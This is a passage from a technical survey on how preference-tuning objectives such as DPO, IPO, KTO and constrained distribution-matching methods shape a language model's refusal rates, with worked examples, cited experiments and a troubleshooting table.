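With q0 = 10% and τ = 0.1, label shares of 52%, 60% and 100% lead to refusal probabilities of 12%, 23% and 94%. The response is much weaker than DPO's at β = 0.1 and remains finite when labels are unanimous.

A fixed margin still does not fix the refusal rate. Adding 5 to the log-odds of refusal raises a request's refusal probability from 0.1% to 13%, from 1% to 60%, or from 10% to 94%. The average over a month of traffic therefore depends on how many requests start at each level. A developer can try several values of τ and measure the rate after each, much as they would with the mix of training examples, but a value that works for one model or distribution may fail for another.

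Like DPO's loss, IPO's ignores responses outside each pair. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) notes that IPO's loss controls the ratio between the probabilities of two responses without keeping either probability near its original value, so many different models can minimise it. Azar and colleagues prove that the optimum is unique, but their proof requires the pairs to cover every response the reference model could give, which no dataset does.

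Even with full coverage, IPO's optimum depends on which responses the developer shows to annotators. Suppose that 60% of people prefer a refusal to a good answer, 80% prefer the good answer to a poor one, and 86% prefer the refusal to the poor one. Suppose also that the starting model is equally likely to refuse and to give the good answer. If the pairs contain only refusals and good answers, IPO with τ = 0.1 makes refusal 2.7 times as likely as the good answer. If 80% of the responses shown to annotators are poor answers, the ratio falls to 2.0, even though people's preferences are the same. Chen, He and colleagues show that this effect can change the ranking of responses when preferences are less orderly than these.

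### Preferences and prevalences

In *Preference learning made easy*, Zhang and Ranganath (2025) ask what score for a model can be justified from a preference dataset alone. Such a dataset consists of a distribution of requests, two sources of responses, and the probability that people prefer one response to the other. They set two conditions for the score. The first, preference-consistency, requires that a higher preference probability mean a higher score when there is only one request and the model and its competitor each give only one response. The second, prevalence-consistency, requires each request and response to count in proportion to how often it occurs. For example, a model that gives one response 30% of the time and another 70% of the time must score 0.3 times the first response's score plus 0.7 times the second's.

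They prove that only a form of win rate meets both conditions. Win rate is the chance that people prefer the model's response to a competitor's, averaged over requests and over both models' responses. The general form can also rescale the preference probabilities before averaging, without changing their order.

For one request, a model that refuses with probability q has a win rate of q times the score for refusing plus (1 − q) times the score for complying, which is a straight line in q. If 52% of people prefer refusal and the competitor refuses 10% of the time, the line is 0.498 + 0.02q. A model that refuses 20% of the time wins 50.2% of comparisons, and one that always refuses wins 51.8%. A straight line is highest at one end, so no set of preferences can make 20% score higher than both 0% and 100%. The win rate over many requests is an average of such lines, so it can't single out a target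 like B = 0.5%.

The proof covers only what preference pairs alone can justify. Developers can still use a target from another source, such as a cap on refusals or a judgment of how bad each kind of mistake is, but they have to add it to the objective or check it separately.

DPO doesn't reliably improve win rate either. Its pairs come from a fixed dataset, so once training changes the model, they no longer reflect how often it gives each response. A model can lower its DPO loss by separating the two responses in a pair more clearly, yet lose win rate by moving most of its probability to a worse response outside the dataset. Zhang and Ranganath show that the mismatch between loss and win rate can remain even when the pairs come from the current model throughout training. They advise choosing between saved versions of a model by a measure other than the loss. For a refusal target, that measure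 should be the refusal rates.

### If each request should always get the same response

One objection is that intermediate refusal probabilities are usually mistakes. A sensible policy always refuses a given request or always answers it, so DPO's tendency to turn a clear majority into near-certainty would be an advantage. Rafailov and colleagues similarly argue that a model should know about a misconception held by half of people without repeating it in half of its answers. The cost rule also gives one correct decision for each request, and users can't get around a consistent refusal by retrying.

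This is a good reason to accept probabilities near 0 and 1, but the labels may put the switch between them in the wrong place. With q0 = 10% and β = 0.1, the model becomes more likely to refuse than to answer when about 55.5% of labels favour refusal. Under the cost rule with the earlier 50-to-1 costs, it should refuse once the probability of harm passes 2%. Suppose annotators vote for refusal only when they think a request is harmful, and 10% of them think so. If their votes are a fair guide to the probability of harm, the model should refuse, but after training it would almost always answer.

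If annotators applied the 2% threshold themselves, most would vote for refusal in this case, and the majority would be right on the labelled requests as long as the annotators judged the risk well. Even then, the model can't treat requests differently if it can't tell them apart. In the earlier lock example, log loss leads the model to refuse 75% of both the harmful and the harmless questions, while DPO at β = 0.1 leads it to refuse nearly all of them.

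The other problem is that a cap applies to the total refusal rate. If most annotators favour refusal on 0.8% of harmless requests and the cap is 0.5%, the model has to answer some requests that most annotators wanted it to refuse. A developer could rank requests by the share of annotators who favoured refusal and raise the cut-off until the total is within the cap, but this is a separate step that needs its own measurement and several labels per request.

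### If a reward model scores the responses

RLHF has some advantages over DPO here. Azar and colleagues point out that unanimous labels require infinite rewards, but developers regularise the reward model, so its rewards stay finite and the KL penalty keeps its effect. The reward model also scores the language model's own responses, so RLHF can correct a drift towards confused replies if the reward model gives them low scores.

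Even with a perfect reward model, the refusal probability would depend on q0 and β. The reward gap between refusing and complying would be logit(p), and the optimum would match DPO's. Xiao and colleagues prove that RLHF's KL penalty passes the reference model's bias on to the tuned model even when the reward model represents people's preferences exactly. In the two-response case, q equals p if β = 1 and the reference model is equally likely to refuse and comply. Without the penalty, RLHF's optimum always gives the majority's choice, even when the split is 51 to 49.

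Xiao and colleagues propose replacing the KL penalty with a term that rewards varied responses. With the right weight, this makes q equal to p whatever the starting model. In practice they apply the term only to responses that resemble natural language, and the match is far from exact. For Llama-2-7B, the KL divergence between the trained model and the reward model's preferences fell from 2.23 to 1.57. An exact match would also tie the refusal rate to annotators' preferences rather than to the developer's target. If annotators were split 52 to 48 in favour of refusing a request, the model would refuse it 52% of the time, even if the developer wanted 1%.

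Rewards learned from pairs are also hard to compare between requests. Rafailov and colleagues prove that adding a constant to the rewards of all responses to one request changes neither the predicted preferences nor the optimal model. So a reward of 3 for refusing one request and 1 for refusing another doesn't mean the model should refuse the first more often. How often the model should refuse each request depends on the gap between its rewards for refusing and complying, and the pairs don't constrain the sum of those gaps across requests.

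Reinforcement learning may also end up far from its optimum. Zhang and Ranganath trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model with RLHF on two preference datasets, with preference labels from another model. On the dataset for which they published the comparison, RLHF's win rates were well below those expected at the optimum. Replacing the learned reward model with the labeling model didn't help. At β = 0.1 on that dataset, the win rate was 53.7% with the labeling model and 66.7% with the learned reward model. Across all their runs, the training loss predicted the win rate better than β or the source of the rewards did. A developer who knew p, q0 and β exactly would therefore still have to measure the refusal rate after training.

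## What preference tuning has done to refusal rates, and changes to the loss

Preference tuning has both raised and lowered refusal rates, sometimes against the developer's intention. In the best-documented case, training meant only to increase refusals cut one model's refusal rate by more than half. Developers can prevent particular failures by choosing the pairs more carefully or adding terms to the loss, but neither change lets them specify a target such as B = 0.5%.

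### Refusal training that reduced refusals

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) gave what seems to be the first clear demonstration in *Unintentional Unalignment*. They wanted two small chat models, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, to refuse more of the unsafe prompts in SORRY-Bench, a refusal test. For each prompt, they sampled two responses from the model itself, and a judge labelled each as a refusal or not. They ranked refusals above answers and used a reward model to break ties. They then trained each model on its own pairs with DPO.

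On the training prompts, Gemma's refusal rate fell from 80.5% to 54.8% and Llama's from 74.4% to 33.4%. Refusals fell by similar amounts on held-out prompts. A trade-off with helpfulness can't explain the fall, because the training included nothing to keep the models helpful.

The models already refused most of these prompts, so more than 70% of the pairs consisted of two refusals. Such pairs show which refusal is better, but not whether the model should refuse. DPO does not constrain the combined probability of the two responses, and in these runs it fell while harmful answers became more likely.

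Razin and colleagues use the term "likelihood displacement" for cases where the loss goes down while the preferred response becomes less likely. They reproduced it with a single prompt and one-word responses. When they trained OLMo-1B, a small open model, to favour "No" over "Never", the probability of "No" dropped from 0.85 to 0.01 on average across ten runs. "Yes" was among the words whose probability rose most.

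### How both responses lose probability

A language model assigns a higher probability to a possible next token the better that token's output vector matches the model's internal vector for the text so far. DPO pushes the internal vector in the direction of the preferred token's output vector minus the rejected token's. The subtraction cancels whatever the two tokens have in common, so when they are similar, the remaining direction may have little to do with the preferred token's meaning.

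In an invented one-dimensional example of this effect, "Yes" is at −1, "No" at 1 and "Never" at 1.5 on a scale from agreement to disagreement. If "No" is the preferred answer and "Never" the rejected one, training moves the internal vector in the direction of "No" minus "Never", which is −0.5, towards agreement. One step of that size changes the score of "No" by −0.5, "Never" by −0.75 and "Yes" by +0.5. "No" gains on "Never", as the loss requires, but "Yes" gains on both.

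For longer responses, the internal vectors at every token matter. Razin and colleagues derived a score for each pair, the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES):

CHES = ⟨H₁, H₂⟩ − ‖H₁‖²

H₁ is the sum of the internal vectors over the preferred response, and H₂ is the same sum over the rejected one. The first term reflects how much lowering the probability of the rejected response also lowers that of the preferred one. The second reflects how much training directly raises the probability of the preferred response. Two similar refusals score high whichever one is labeled preferred. This fits another of the researchers' findings, that choosing the preferred refusal at random gave similar results.

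The researchers then kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores, after adjusting for length. Refusal rates rose instead of falling, and they rose more than they did from keeping every pair and adding a supervised fine-tuning term to the loss. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs also raised refusal rates, but keeping more than that made them fall again.

Pairs with two refusals or two answers tended to score higher than pairs with one of each. Training on either kind of matching pair alone lowered the refusal rate. A developer can therefore probably get much of the benefit by removing all matching pairs. The developer still needs to measure B separately, because all the remaining pairs on unsafe prompts favour refusal.

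*C2-DPO* (Asadi, Han and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation that also applies to dissimilar pairs. It shows that the DPO loss can also be derived from an objective that penalises changes only to the probabilities of responses in the dataset. At that objective's optimum, a response in the dataset loses at least 63% of its probability if any response outside the dataset has an equal or higher reward. Most responses probably meet this condition, since a dataset often contains only two responses to each request. The result doesn't apply to the standard RLHF objective, whose KL penalty covers every response.

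Later experiments have also found displacement, but the refusal rate doesn't always fall with it. In the Arabic study, the same DPO recipe made one model refuse less and another more. *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization* (Zhao, Cai and colleagues, 2025) found that after DPO, models that had begun an unsafe response were less likely than before to switch to the refusal in their training data. Yet refusal rates on XSTest, the over-refusal test, rose from 40.9% to 45.6% for Llama-3-8B and from 42.2% to 43.8% for Gemma-2-2B.

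The XSTest figures that Zhao and colleagues treat as refusals of benign requests probably include refusals of unsafe ones too. XSTest has 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe ones. All the published rates match a whole number of refusals out of 450, and several match no whole number out of 250. If the count covers both kinds of prompt, a model that refused exactly the unsafe ones would score 44.4%. Llama's rise from 184 to 205 refusals could then be an increase in H, in B or in both.

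### Changing the pairs

Two developers changed their preference pairs because their models refused too much. *ToolRLA* (Liu, 2026) describes an assistant for financial advisers that must not promise returns or recommend individual shares. After supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, Liu applied DPO with 2,038 pairs labelled by compliance officers. The model then over-refused 8% of the time. Over-refusal fell to 1.5% after Liu added about 300 pairs that favoured a helpful answer over an overcautious one and raised β from 0.1 to 0.2. The DPO stage also raised the compliance rejection rate to 96% on an internal test.

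Liu made both changes at once, so their separate effects are unknown. Under the formula for DPO's optimum, doubling β halves the shift in log-odds, so β alone could account for most of the improvement. If the model refused 0.5% of these requests before DPO, halving the shift would lower the refusal rate after DPO from 8% to 2.0% without any new pairs. If it refused 0.25%, the result would be 1.5%. This calculation treats all requests alike and assumes that the labels weren't unanimous. A developer would need two more runs, each with only one of the changes, to find out which mattered.

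The source of the refusals in the training data can matter as much as their number. In *Index SLM Technical Report*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe a small Chinese and English model built at the video company Bilibili. For safety training, they compared two kinds of preferred response, refusals written by people and refusals the model wrote when a system prompt told it to decline. Training on the human-written refusals inflated the refusal rate and made the model forget other skills, while training on the model's own refusals did neither.

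Li and colleagues attribute the difference to perplexity, a measure of how unlikely a text is under the model. The human-written refusals had high perplexity, so the model had to change a great deal to produce them. The pairs also differed in style, and training may have taught the model both the style and the decision to refuse. The report describes the effect without giving refusal rates, so it is evidence of the effect's direction but not its size. The result agrees with the political-persuasion study, where using the model's own answers to harmless prompts reduced over-refusal.

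Razin and colleagues' results don't necessarily contradict this, although their failed pairs came from the model itself and a dataset of responses from many other models worked well. Their failed pairs mostly contained two refusals, whereas Li and colleagues paired a refusal with the model's ordinary response. Together, the two studies suggest using pairs in which only one response is a refusal and both are otherwise in the model's own style.

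### Fixing absolute probabilities

Several newer losses are designed to control the probability of each response separately, which DPO does not do. Let u₁ be ln[π(y₁|x)/π₀(y₁|x)], the log of the factor by which training has multiplied the preferred response's probability, and let u₂ be the same quantity for the rejected response. The DPO loss is −ln σ(β(u₁ − u₂)). It depends only on the difference between u₁ and u₂, so both responses can become less likely even as the loss decreases.

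Xiao, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Cal-DPO*, give each of them a target:

−ln σ(u₁ − u₂) + (u₁ − 1/(2β))² + (u₂ + 1/(2β))²

The squared terms pull u₁ towards 1/(2β) and u₂ towards −1/(2β). With β = 0.1, the preferred response should become about 148 times as likely as before, and the rejected one about 1/148 as likely. "Calibrated" in the method's name means that the learned rewards match the scale of the true ones. If the true rewards are unknown, *Cal-DPO* assigns 1/2 to the preferred response and −1/2 to the rejected one. In a test on general preference data, DPO lowered the probability of the preferred responses, while Cal-DPO raised it.

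A fixed multiple, like IPO's fixed margin, doesn't give a fixed refusal rate, because requests start at different refusal probabilities. The target can also be impossible, since a response with a probability of 10% can't become 148 times as likely. In practice, any one wording of a refusal has a tiny probability, so the model can meet the target for that wording while its overall refusal probability could be almost anything.

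C2-DPO, the method that Asadi and colleagues propose, limits how much probability the pair can lose:

−ln σ(β(u₁ − u₂)) + λ(u₁ + u₂)²

The penalty is zero when the preferred response's probability rises by the same factor as the rejected one's falls, which keeps the product of the two constant. The weight λ sets how strictly training enforces this. Suppose a refusal starts at 4% and an answer at 16%, and training makes the refusal four times as likely as the answer. With the product fixed, the refusal ends at 16% and the answer at 4%. Under plain DPO, the loss would be the same if the refusal ended at 0.04% and the answer at 0.01%.

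The penalty prevents that collapse, but the final 16% still depends on the starting probabilities, the labels and β. The penalty may also limit how much the model learns. Liu and Yan (2026), in *When Scores Conflict with Preferences*, compared C2-DPO with plain DPO on a dataset of helpfulness ratings. Plain DPO raised the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one from 45.4% to 56.6%, while C2-DPO raised it only to 45.7%. In theory the penalty allows the gap between the two responses' probabilities to grow, so a smaller λ might have let the model learn more.

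### A separate term for refusals

DPO's push towards a refusal weakens once the refusal has gained enough on the harmful answer, even if the refusal is still unlikely. With β = 0.5, the weight on that push is 0.5 at the start and 0.007 by the time u₁ − u₂ reaches 10. Zhao and colleagues' loss, Dual-Objective Optimization for Refusal (DOOR), separates the two responses:

−ln π(y₁|x′) − (2/β) ln σ(−βu₂)

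Here y₁ is the refusal and u₂ is the harmful answer. The first term is the log loss from supervised fine-tuning, so its weight on the refusal doesn't shrink. The second makes the harmful answer less likely, whatever happens to the refusal. The input x′ is the request, sometimes followed by the opening words of a harmful answer, so the model also learns to stop partway through one. A further term covers ordinary instructions with helpful answers, and it had 80% of the total weight in the experiments.

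In one adversarial test on Llama-3-8B, DPO reduced the rate of harmful responses from 54.7% to 21.0%, and DOOR reduced it to 5.5%. Supervised fine-tuning that included the same kind of partial answers reached 7.1%, so the log-loss term probably accounts for most of DOOR's advantage over DPO. DOOR left the refusal rate on XSTest almost unchanged at 40.7%. A variant that gives more weight to the tokens that mark a refusal reduced harmful responses further, to 3.4%, but raised the XSTest refusal rate to 44.0%.

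Of the losses covered here, DOOR comes closest to setting an actual refusal probability, because its first term is lowest when the model always gives the recorded refusal. It can therefore be used to raise H, but it can't be set to target 95%. B depends on how far refusals spread and on whether the ordinary instructions include harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

### Correcting for pairs that raise a cost

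People may prefer a response that is worse on some other measure, such as length or accuracy. Liu and Yan call such a comparison a conflict pair. Their method, Conflict-aware DPO (CoDPO), reduces the influence of these pairs:

−w ln σ(β(u₁ − u₂ + kd))

The quantity d is the cost of the preferred response minus the cost of the rejected one, and k is a strength that training can increase. The weight w is 1 for ordinary pairs and between 0 and 1 for conflict pairs. Before training, CoDPO divides the total cost reduction across ordinary pairs by the total cost increase across conflict pairs. If this ratio is at least 1, CoDPO uses plain DPO. Otherwise, the ratio becomes the average weight of the conflict pairs.

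To apply this to over-refusal, a developer could give each refusal of a harmless request a cost of 1 and each answer a cost of 0. If 600 pairs favour refusing and 240 favour answering, CoDPO would balance the two sides by giving the 600 pairs an average weight of 0.4 (240/600). This is meant to keep the cost where it started, so it could help a developer who is happy with the current B and wants to train something else, but not one who needs to change B.

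CoDPO also measures drift rather than a refusal rate. Liu and Yan define drift as the change in expected cost over the two recorded responses in each pair, with their probabilities rescaled to add up to 1. This leaves out probability that moves to any other response, so the refusal rate can change even when drift is zero. The costs in their experiments were length, incorrectness and a safety score, none of which counts refusals.

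The size of the improvement is also uncertain. In the main comparison, plain DPO increased expected response length by 59 characters and CoDPO by 18.7. Another experiment in the same paper, on the same dataset, gives an increase of 20 characters for plain DPO, which would make CoDPO almost no better.

### KTO and its two weights

Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO), which Ethayarajh and colleagues proposed in 2024, doesn't need pairs. It learns from single responses marked good or bad, a format that suits refusal data because a user's complaint about one refusal is enough to make an example. Writing u for the log of the factor by which training has changed a response's probability, the loss is

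w_g[1 − σ(β(u − z))] for a good response, and

w_b[1 − σ(β(z − u))] for a bad one.

The reference point z is an estimate of the KL divergence from the reference model, and the training code treats z as a constant in each update. Training raises u for good responses and lowers it for bad ones. The weights w_g and w_b set how much good and bad examples count, and developers often use them to compensate when one kind is much more common.

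These weights act as costs. Take a group of requests that the model can't tell apart, a share p of which are harmful, and suppose that raters mark a refusal good if the request was harmful and bad if it wasn't. The average loss on the refusals is

p·w_g + [(1 − p)w_b − p·w_g] × σ(β(u − z)).

This is linear in σ, so its minimum is at one end. Training makes refusals more likely if p > w_b/(w_g + w_b) and less likely otherwise. This condition has the same form as the cost rule, p > a/(a + b), and it also produces a decision for each group rather than a rate.

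In the lock example, 75% of the questions are harmful. With equal weights, KTO pushes the model towards refusing every question, including the harmless ones. It pushes against refusing only when bad labels count more than three times as much as good ones, and no pair of weights makes 75% or any other intermediate refusal rate the optimum. Real runs may stop at an intermediate rate because the gradient shrinks as u moves far from z, but where they stop depends on how long the model is trained.

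The two standard weights also can't penalise one kind of mistake more than the other. If w_b is three times w_g, training favours refusals only when p is above 75% and answers only when p is below 25%. Between those values, it makes both less likely and some other response more likely. To get the cost rule, a developer can instead weight each example by its request, using b if the request is harmful and a if it is harmless, whether the response is labelled good or bad.

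The mix of training examples also changes the threshold. With a = 1 and b = 50, KTO's threshold is about 2% in the training data. If half the training requests are harmful but only 0.2% of real requests are, the model would refuse real requests with as little as a 0.004% chance of being harmful. To restore the 2% threshold in real traffic, the developer would have to reduce the weight on harmful examples from 50 to about 0.1, and would still have to measure B and adjust the weights by trial.

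Razin and colleagues left open whether likelihood displacement occurs with KTO. KTO acts directly on good responses, which should help, but in Liu and Yan's tests it had the side effect of increasing expected response length by 72 characters. Reducing the weight of conflict pairs reduced the increase to 16 characters.

### When a preference run misses its target

Most causes of a missed target can be detected in the training pairs, the saved checkpoints or a few hundred sampled responses. The developer should change only one thing per run, or the next result will be as hard to interpret as ToolRLA's.

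| Symptom | Likely cause | Check | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| H fell although the labels favoured refusal | Many pairs contain two refusals or two answers | Count pairs by type; see whether preferred responses lost probability | Keep pairs with one of each, filter by CHES score, or add a log-loss term on refusals |
| H rose, but B rose too | Few pairs favour answering harmless look-alikes, or β is too low | Count the pairs in which a refusal of a harmless request loses | Add such pairs; in a separate run, raise β |
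| B rose on unrelated topics and other skills got worse | The preferred refusals are in a style the model rarely uses | Compare the perplexity of preferred and rejected responses under the reference model | Use refusals that the model wrote itself and a judge has checked |
| Refusals and good answers both became rarer | Probability moved to responses outside the pairs | Read a sample of responses labelled as neither | Add a C2-DPO penalty or a log-loss term on good responses |
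| The rates keep changing as training continues | Unanimous labels give DPO no finite optimum | Measure B and H at several checkpoints | Stop at a checkpoint that meets the target, or use a loss with a finite margin, such as IPO |
| The rates barely moved | β or an added penalty is too strong, or the model almost never refused at the start | Compare log-odds before and after training | Reduce β or the penalty, or teach refusals first with supervised fine-tuning |
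| After KTO, the model refuses nearly all ambiguous requests | The weights and the training mix put the threshold too low | Work out the threshold for real traffic | Reduce the weight on harmful examples and add contrast examples |
| A recipe that worked on one model fails on another | The models had different refusal rates at the start | Measure B and H for both reference models | Choose the pairs and β separately for each model |

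## Training objectives that state the rate as a constraint

A developer can write a target refusal rate into the training objective. The goal is then to change the current model as little as possible while making it refuse that share of requests. In theory this sets the rate, which preference losses don't do. But the best experiments so far have set the rates of other attributes. They were least accurate for rare events, and refusals of harmless requests are usually rare.

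### The closest model that meets the target

Take one request that the reference model π₀ refuses with probability q0, and suppose the developer wants a refusal probability of t. Many models would meet that target, including some that write nonsense whenever they don't refuse. The objective picks the one with the smallest KL divergence from the reference model:

minimise KL(π‖π₀), subject to π refusing with probability t.

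This divergence has three parts: the change in how often the model refuses, the change in how it words its refusals, and the change in its answers. Only the first part has to change. The other two are zero if every refusal keeps its probability relative to other refusals, and every answer relative to other answers. The solution is therefore

π(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) × exp(α f(y)),

where f(y) is 1 if the response y is a refusal and 0 if it isn't, and ∝ means that the probabilities are then rescaled to add up to 1. This is an exponential tilt. It multiplies the odds of refusal by exp(α), so the shift that reaches the target is

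α = logit(t) − logit(q0).

Going from 10% to 20%, for example, takes an α of 0.81 and a KL divergence of 0.044.

The RLHF optimum has the same form, with a reward of α for refusing and β = 1. But here the developer calculates the shift from the starting refusal rate q0, instead of letting the labels determine it as in DPO, so the final rate equals the target t for any q0 between 0 and 1.

### One shift for every request

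For an overall target, the objective minimises the average KL divergence over the request distribution, and the average refusal probability has to equal t. If requests of type i make up a share wᵢ of traffic, setting the derivative to zero gives

logit(qᵢ) = logit(q0ᵢ) + α,

with the same α for every type, chosen so that the sum of wᵢqᵢ is t. The shifts are equal because the KL cost of a small further change in a request's refusal probability is proportional to how far its log-odds have already moved. If one request had moved further than another, the model could reach the same overall rate at a lower cost by evening them out.

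In this invented example, a model refuses 5.2% of its traffic and the developer wants 3%:

| Group | Share of traffic | Refused before | One overall target | Separate targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary harmless requests | 90% | 1% | 0.33% | 0.28% |
| Sensitive but harmless requests | 8% | 30% | 12.3% | 10.6% |
| Harmful requests | 2% | 95% | 86.1% | 95% |
| All requests | 100% | 5.2% | 3.0% | 3.0% |

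Meeting the overall target requires an α of about −1.12. No simple formula gives this number, but the overall rate always rises with α, so a computer can quickly find the right α by trial and error. *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (2026) relies on the same property in constrained reinforcement learning, where a closed-form solution leaves a single multiplier to search for. Putting the two overall rates into the one-request formula gives the wrong shift, −0.57, which would leave the model still refusing 3.9% of its traffic.

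With an overall target (fourth column), the refusal rate for harmful requests falls by nine percentage points, because the objective gives a refusal the same value whether or not the request is harmful. Per million requests, the model would answer about 2,780 harmful ones, up from 1,000.

In the last column, B and H have separate constraints. Keeping H at 95% uses 1.9 of the 3 points, which leaves 1.1% of traffic for harmless refusals, so B is 1.12%. The harmless groups all shift by −1.28, and the harmful group doesn't shift. The average KL divergence rises only from 0.011 to 0.012, so in theory protecting H requires very little extra divergence.

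The calculation assumes that the model can tell the groups apart. Even if it can, the constraint on B leaves the sensitive group with a refusal rate of 10.6%, nearly 40 times the rate for ordinary requests. A developer who finds that unacceptable has to give the group its own target.

### Where the method comes from

Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020), in *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, proposed this objective for language models and tested it on GPT-2. They distinguish a pointwise constraint, which every output must satisfy, from a distributional constraint, which applies to outputs as a group. In their example, every text must be about sports (pointwise) and half must mention a female character (distributional). A target for B is also a distributional constraint.

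Their method first estimates α by drawing many texts from the original model, weighting each text that has the attribute by exp(α), and adjusting α until the weighted share of texts with the attribute matches the target. Khalifa and colleagues stop when the squared gap between the share and the target is below 0.01. With one attribute, that allows a gap of up to ten percentage points, which is far too loose for a B of 0.5%.

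The next stage trains a model to match the tilted distribution, using an algorithm called distributional policy gradient. The algorithm samples a text and raises its probability under the trained model, weighting the update by the text's tilted probability divided by its probability under the model that generated it. Whenever the trained model gets closer to the tilted distribution than the sampling model is, it replaces the sampling model.

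When the samples come from the original model, this amounts to supervised fine-tuning on the model's own responses, with a different weight on the refusals. In the sensitive group above, 1,000 responses would include 300 refusals. Weighting each refusal by exp(−1.12), or 0.326, makes them count as 98, while the 700 answers keep a weight of 1. Refusals then make up 12.3% of the total weight, so log loss is lowest when the model refuses 12.3% of the time. A developer with a supervised fine-tuning pipeline could therefore try this without reinforcement learning code.

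A later version of the algorithm subtracts a baseline from the weights to make the gradients less noisy. In *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2022), it satisfied the constraints better than the original on seven of ten tasks, four of which had distributional constraints.

The original method works on a model that writes text without a prompt, but an assistant responds to requests. In *Controlling Conditional Language Models without Catastrophic Forgetting*, Korbak, Elsahar and colleagues (2021) extended the method to models that take an input and called it conditional distributional policy gradients. Each input has its own target distribution, and one model learns to match all of them as closely as it can on average.

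The main complication is that the factor that rescales each tilted distribution differs between inputs. For a refusal tilt it is 1 − q0 + q0 exp(α). With α = −1.12, this is 0.99 for a request that the model refuses 1% of the time and 0.36 for one refused 95% of the time. If the training code left this factor out, the second request would count about a third as much as the first. Korbak and colleagues estimate the factor for each input from a batch of samples. A version that used the same factor for every input did much worse in their translation test.

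In that test, a small translation model had to write number words as digits, such as "2" for "two". It did so in 0.6% of translations before training and about 70% afterwards, with almost no loss of quality. Ordinary reinforcement learning also satisfied the constraint more often, but only by adding all the digits to the end of each translation. Refusal training could fail similarly if the judge looks for phrases, since a model might learn to put an apology before a full answer.

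Korbak and colleagues describe only pointwise constraints. A pointwise constraint on refusals would make the model always refuse a request or never refuse it. To set a rate in between, a developer would have to combine the paper's treatment of inputs with the exponential tilt from the earlier work.

### Penalising the gap

Smith, Diamant and Trippe (2025), in *Calibrating Generative Models to Distributional Constraints*, developed two versions of the method that also work for models of images and proteins. They call the approach CGM, for "calibrating generative models". The first version, CGM-relax, replaces the exact constraint with a penalty. For one refusal target, the loss is

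(q − t)² + λ KL(π‖π₀),

where q is the model's current refusal rate and λ is the weight on staying close to the reference model.

Training can't compute q exactly, so at each step it samples M responses, has a judge label them, and uses the share of refusals, s. The squared gap (s − t)² is too large on average, because chance makes s differ from t even when q equals t. Smith and colleagues subtract an estimate of the excess, which for refusals gives

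(s − t)² − s(1 − s)/(M − 1).

This correction matters most for small targets. The excess, q(1 − q)/M, shrinks as q approaches zero, so without the correction, training would push the refusal rate below the target. With batches of 100, the uncorrected penalty would be lowest at a refusal rate of 2.5% for a target of 3%, and at exactly zero for a target of 0.5%.

The gradient needs some care as well, because changing the model changes which responses it samples, and a refusal label has no derivative. CGM uses the standard solution from reinforcement learning, which multiplies the gradient of each response's log-probability by a number. For the penalty, that number works out as

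2 × (the response's own label − t) × (the share of refusals among the other responses − t),

where the label is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. Suppose the target is 3% and 5% of the other responses are refusals. A refusal then gets 0.039 and an answer gets −0.0012. Training lowers the loss, so it makes the refusal less likely and the answer slightly more likely. If refusals were rarer than the target, both signs would flip. The KL part works in a similar way, using the log of the ratio between each response's current and original probabilities, minus the average for the other responses.

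λ determines how close the model gets to the target. The loss is lowest when

logit(q) = logit(q0) − 2(q − t)/λ,

so some of the gap always remains. For a model that starts at 5% with a target of 1%, the results are:

| λ | Refusal rate at the minimum |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.2% |
| 0.01 | 1.6% |
| 0.001 | 1.08% |
| 0.0001 | 1.01% |

Refusal targets need an unusually small λ because the gaps are small and squaring shrinks them much further. A gap of four percentage points adds only 0.0016 to the loss. Smith and colleagues choose λ by training once for each value on a grid and comparing the results. In one set of simulations, they kept the largest λ that removed 90% of the error. The same rule is sensible for refusals if the developer can tolerate the remaining 10%.

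### Turning the target into a reward

The second version, CGM-reward, estimates α before training and then uses it as a reward. It samples N responses from the reference model and finds the share of refusals, s₀. For one request, the estimate is

α = logit(t) − logit(s₀).

The model then trains with a reward of α for each refusal, minus the KL divergence from the reference model. A negative α penalizes refusals. This version has no λ to choose, so Smith and colleagues suggest trying it first when computing power is limited.

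The estimate is poor when refusals are rare. Its variance is about 1/(N × q0 × (1 − q0)), so with 1,000 samples and a q0 of 1%, the standard error of α is 0.32. A developer aiming for 0.5% could easily end up between 0.36% and 0.69%. With 100,000 samples, the number Smith and colleagues used in their simulations, the range narrows to 0.48% to 0.52%. If no sample is a refusal, α has no finite value. That would happen 37% of the time with 1,000 samples and a q0 of 0.1%.

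An overall target also requires several responses to each request. With one response each, a refusal rate of 3% could mean that the model refuses every request 3% of the time, or that it always refuses 3% of requests and never refuses the rest. A modest shift would halve the rate in the first case, but no finite shift would change it in the second. CGM-relax doesn't require α and measures the current rate at every step, so it is probably better for targets such as B and H that average over many requests.

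In the simulations, CGM-relax removed most of the error with up to 1,000 constraints at once, while CGM-reward usually couldn't find a valid set of α values for more than 30. Smith and colleagues also tried adjusting a Lagrange multiplier during training, as some reinforcement learning methods do. It did about as well as CGM-relax but added another setting to tune.

### Evidence from stories and images

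In the test closest to refusal training, the researchers asked Gemma-2-9B-IT, a chat model from Google, for short children's stories about characters with various professions. The lawyer was female in only 18% of its stories about a lawyer, although 41% of American lawyers were women in 2024. Prompting the model to choose male and female characters with equal probability reduced the imbalance, but much of it remained.

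The constraint required male and female characters to be equally common for each of eight professions. At each of 200 training steps, the model wrote 64 stories per profession, and a simple program guessed the character's gender from pronouns, titles and first names. The loss summed eight CGM losses, one for each profession. Training changed only a small set of added parameters and took about six hours on one graphics processor.

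CGM-relax reduced the average imbalance by up to 94%, compared with about 81% for the method of Khalifa and colleagues, but it moved further from the original model. CGM-reward did slightly better than the older method while staying equally close to the original. Even the model that moved furthest differed from the original by less than 0.01 in average log-probability per token, and the researchers saw no decline in the quality of the stories.

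The balance improved significantly for four of the six professions that were not part of the training and got worse for the other two. If refusals generalise in the same way, meeting a target for B on questions about medicine and chemistry could raise B on questions about law. A developer should therefore include every large topic in the constraint and keep some topics out of training as a check.

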